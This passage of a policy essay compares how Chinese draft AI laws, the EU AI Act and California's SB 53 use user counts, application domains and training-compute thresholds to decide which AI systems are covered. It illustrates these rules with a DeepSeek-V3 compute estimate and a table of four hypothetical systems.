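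This delay matters less because filing is a light duty. Under version 1.0, the authority must record a complete filing and has no stated power to reject it because the product seems risky. Zhang Xinyu warns against letting filing become licensing in practice, and would require filing for unlisted AI with "certain social influence". That phrase could cover a small but influential news service that a user count would miss, but it is much easier to dispute than a user count.

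User scale is therefore a sensible way to decide who files a form but not who needs permission, and Version 2.0 uses it only for filing.

### Numbers in other Chinese rules

Chinese regulators have already set user thresholds elsewhere. The State Council's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, define a large network platform as one with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. It must also have complex operations and data processing that matters to national security, the economy or people's livelihoods, so officials still have to judge the importance of a platform that meets the user threshold.

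A platform can meet the threshold with either registered or active users, so one with 60 million registered accounts cannot avoid it by reporting only its active users. The model law could count users the same way.

Regulators have considered much lower user thresholds for AI that imitates human personality or emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. Their December 2025 consultation draft proposed a security assessment for services with at least 1 million registered users (one-fiftieth of the platform threshold) or 100,000 monthly active users (one-hundredth). The measures took effect in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, but the final figures may differ from those in the draft.

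The gap between the two sets of figures suggests that a single user threshold would not suit every kind of AI. A chatbot that 100,000 people confide in every month may deserve more attention than a photo filter with 10 million users. If the AI law set different thresholds for different uses, the threshold would depend on application domain, and officials would again need to decide which domains are more dangerous.

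### The Zhejiang University draft

Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three research institutes published version 1.0 of their own expert draft in October 2026. Caixin presents it as an answer to practical disputes, such as whether companies may train models on illustrators' work without permission, how liable providers are for a language model's mistakes, and how victims of face-swapped videos can gather evidence. These questions concern rights and liability, and it is unclear from the public account of the draft which AI would face stricter rules.

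The draft responds to complaints about excessive procedures before launch, which might suggest a short permit list or none at all. This is not evidence that its drafters prefer compute, user scale or application domain, because a law can simplify procedures under any of the three triggers.

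## The EU and US compute thresholds, and the same four systems under each rule

The European Union, California and New York have set numerical compute thresholds, which the Chinese drafts leave blank. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is 10^25 training operations, and the two American states use 10^26. The EU's AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, so it applies both a domain test and a compute test.

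### The EU's list of uses

The first trigger in the AI Act depends on what a system is for. *Annex III* lists particular uses in each of eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. These uses include triage of emergency patients and credit scoring. Article 50 of the scholars' draft leaves the status of credit scoring uncertain.

AI can also become high-risk through product law. According to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, this happens when the AI is a product, or a product's safety component, covered by a law such as the Medical Devices Regulation, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

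In critical infrastructure, the EU covers only "safety components", while the scholars' draft covers any AI "applied" there. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a tool that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, but software that forecasts energy demand or monitors the grid's communications for cyberattacks is not.

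Some of the distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, because it considers the tool only indirectly linked to the harm. Yet it accepts that errors could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. A narrower domain test exempts harmless software, but officials then have to make distinctions like this one for every sector.

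### The EU's compute threshold

Lawmakers added the second trigger late. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, they had built the Act around uses of AI before ChatGPT and similar models appeared, and then added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models. CERRE criticises the reliance on a single number as a move away from technology neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how engineers build a product.

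The EU's legal test, though, is capability. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is in the "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Zhang Linghan reads the scholars' draft similarly, with size indicating "a certain capability level".

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that its model will meet it. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the Act's reasoning that training takes so much planning that providers can know before it ends that their model will meet the test. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, proposes notification even earlier, when a company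 commits resources to the training run.

The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that notifies before training has no finished model to test, so it would have to extrapolate from smaller ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

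The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
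- results on capability tests, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, presumed high from 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users, with no figure given

Annex XIII therefore counts compute, parameters and use, the same three things as the scholars' foundation-model item. But the EU uses them to support a case-by-case judgement, and sets a fixed number for the models it expects to matter most. Passing 10,000 business users is not enough by itself to put a model in the class. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the research centre, gives a reason to count users: some harms, such as those from a model's biases, become systemic only when many people rely on it.

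Unlike the scholars' draft, the AI Act also lets a provider request reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, if the provider has new reasons.

### The compute rules came first

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, postponed most of the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

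| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can face fines of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while a hospital's triage system has another year before its high-risk duties begin. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems and had published only one of those standards. The delay in the high-risk duties therefore has little to do with the choice of trigger. China could have the same problem if it designated critical AI before anyone had worked out what a safe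 grid controller or triage tool must do.

### From a federal order to state laws

The American threshold began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

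California then put the 10^26 figure into state law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

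Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. By default, they also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law requires no permit and does not let officials designate a model below the threshold.

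New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The first version covered developers based on how much they spent on compute, but the amendments replaced this with a $500 million revenue test (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The law's compute test is the same as California's. The state's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write detailed rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

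Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but all of these state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two House members, one from each party, had proposed overriding state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models.

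### Where a real model falls

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

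6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek would have had to train the same design on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The result depends on counting only the parameters in use. Putting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, but this would be a mistake because the idle parameters add no computation.

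The formula also leaves out much of what happens after the main training run. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. SB 53 expressly counts this and any later fine-tuning toward the total, and a Chinese threshold would need a similar rule.

### What a compute threshold gets right

Developers can tell before training whether a compute threshold will cover their model, and applying the threshold requires no judgment about which uses are dangerous. It also exempts almost every small company, because few can afford a run of 10^25 operations, let alone 10^26. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in SB 53 that such companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

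That day may come quickly, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate had held since 2023, when EU lawmakers settled on 10^25, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using 216 times less compute (6 × 6 × 6), or about 5 × 10^22 operations.

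The American threshold already misses some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier. Under SB 53, a model below that figure is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the compute a company has may predict its prospects better than the compute it uses to train one model.

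Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A compute threshold does badly on that criterion because public estimates are unreliable, though it does well on the others, which are simplicity and whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered.

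### Up or down?

Lawmakers who agree that a threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. In Europe the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change. But if algorithms are improving sixfold a year, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should be falling.

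Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, the threshold should follow the frontier and can rise as companies train with more compute. If the aim is to catch any model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach, and it will eventually cover so many developers that small ones are no longer exempt. The AI Act and SB 53 are both closer to the first aim, since the Commission is to update its threshold to reflect the state of the art and California's definitions are meant to apply to frontier models. Article 50 of the scholars' draft doesn't indicate which aim it serves, so the departments writing its standards would have to choose one before setting a number.

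Supporters of compute thresholds reply that compute should only be a first filter. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what to require. The EU's presumption and rebuttal work roughly like this.

Using the threshold as a first filter works well against the complaint that it catches harmless models, because a closer review can release them. It works less well against the complaint that it misses efficient models, because nobody reviews a model that falls below the threshold. The EU can still designate such a model if it learns of it in time. California has no equivalent power, so its rule depends more on setting the threshold correctly.

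### Four invented systems

The table applies the two Chinese drafts, the AI Act and SB 53 to four hypothetical systems. In these examples, each company operates where the law applies, and the developer of the largest model has more than $500 million in annual revenue. "Open" means that the legal text leaves the point undecided, and "if" means that the answer depends on facts about the system.

| System | Article 50 (scholars' draft) | CASS 2.0 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
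|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model: 3 × 10^24 operations, 100 million users | Open: no figures for compute, parameters or use | Filing at least; open whether the list requires a permit | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models; open whether the Commission would designate it | Not covered |
| Model of 2 × 10^26 operations, used only inside its developer | Open: no figures, and the research exclusion may apply | Open: permit if listed, otherwise nothing | Probably not covered; open where internal research ends | Covered, with the duties of a large developer |
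| Small medical triage model in five hospitals | Probably critical; open what counts as a "significant" impact | Open: permit if listed, otherwise probably nothing | High-risk if it triages emergency patients; duties start December 2027 | Not covered |
| Small power-grid control system with 40 operators | Critical if the authorities have designated the grid | Open: permit if listed, otherwise nothing | High-risk if it is a safety component; duties start December 2027 | Not covered |

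SB 53 relies on two numbers, so it is clear whether each system is covered, but only one of the four systems is. The law was never meant to deal with hospitals or power grids, so a country that adopted it as its whole definition of critical AI would have to regulate those through other laws.

The chatbot is roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3. Its 100 million users would exceed any plausible filing threshold under the CASS model law. They might not be enough under Article 50, which may also require a model to reach unstated levels of compute and parameters. In the EU, the Commission could designate the chatbot because of its popularity, but would not have to.

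The internal model has used 20 times the EU's compute threshold but may still fall outside the AI Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes research before that point. It is less clear how this applies to a model that spends years writing code for its developer's commercial products. California's law covers the model as soon as training starts, although the public report is due only on release. The CASS permit could apply before research begins, but only if officials had already listed models of this kind.

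For the triage model, compute is irrelevant and the number of users is misleading. If the CASS drafters counted organisations, a model used by five hospitals would have five users, even if it ranked 200,000 patients a year. Under the EU rule, the model's classification depends on whether it triages emergency patients. A tool that sorts routine referrals is not on that part of the high-risk list, although it might still be high-risk as a medical device, with duties from August 2028.

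The grid system has the fewest users and could do the most damage. Officials would have good grounds to put grid control on the CASS permit list if version 2.0 kept the factors in version 1.0. In the EU, a program that decides how to distribute load looks like a safety component, while one that only forecasts demand does not. Under Article 50, the system's status depends on whether the authorities have designated the grid. The operator would know this, but a software company bidding for the contract might not.
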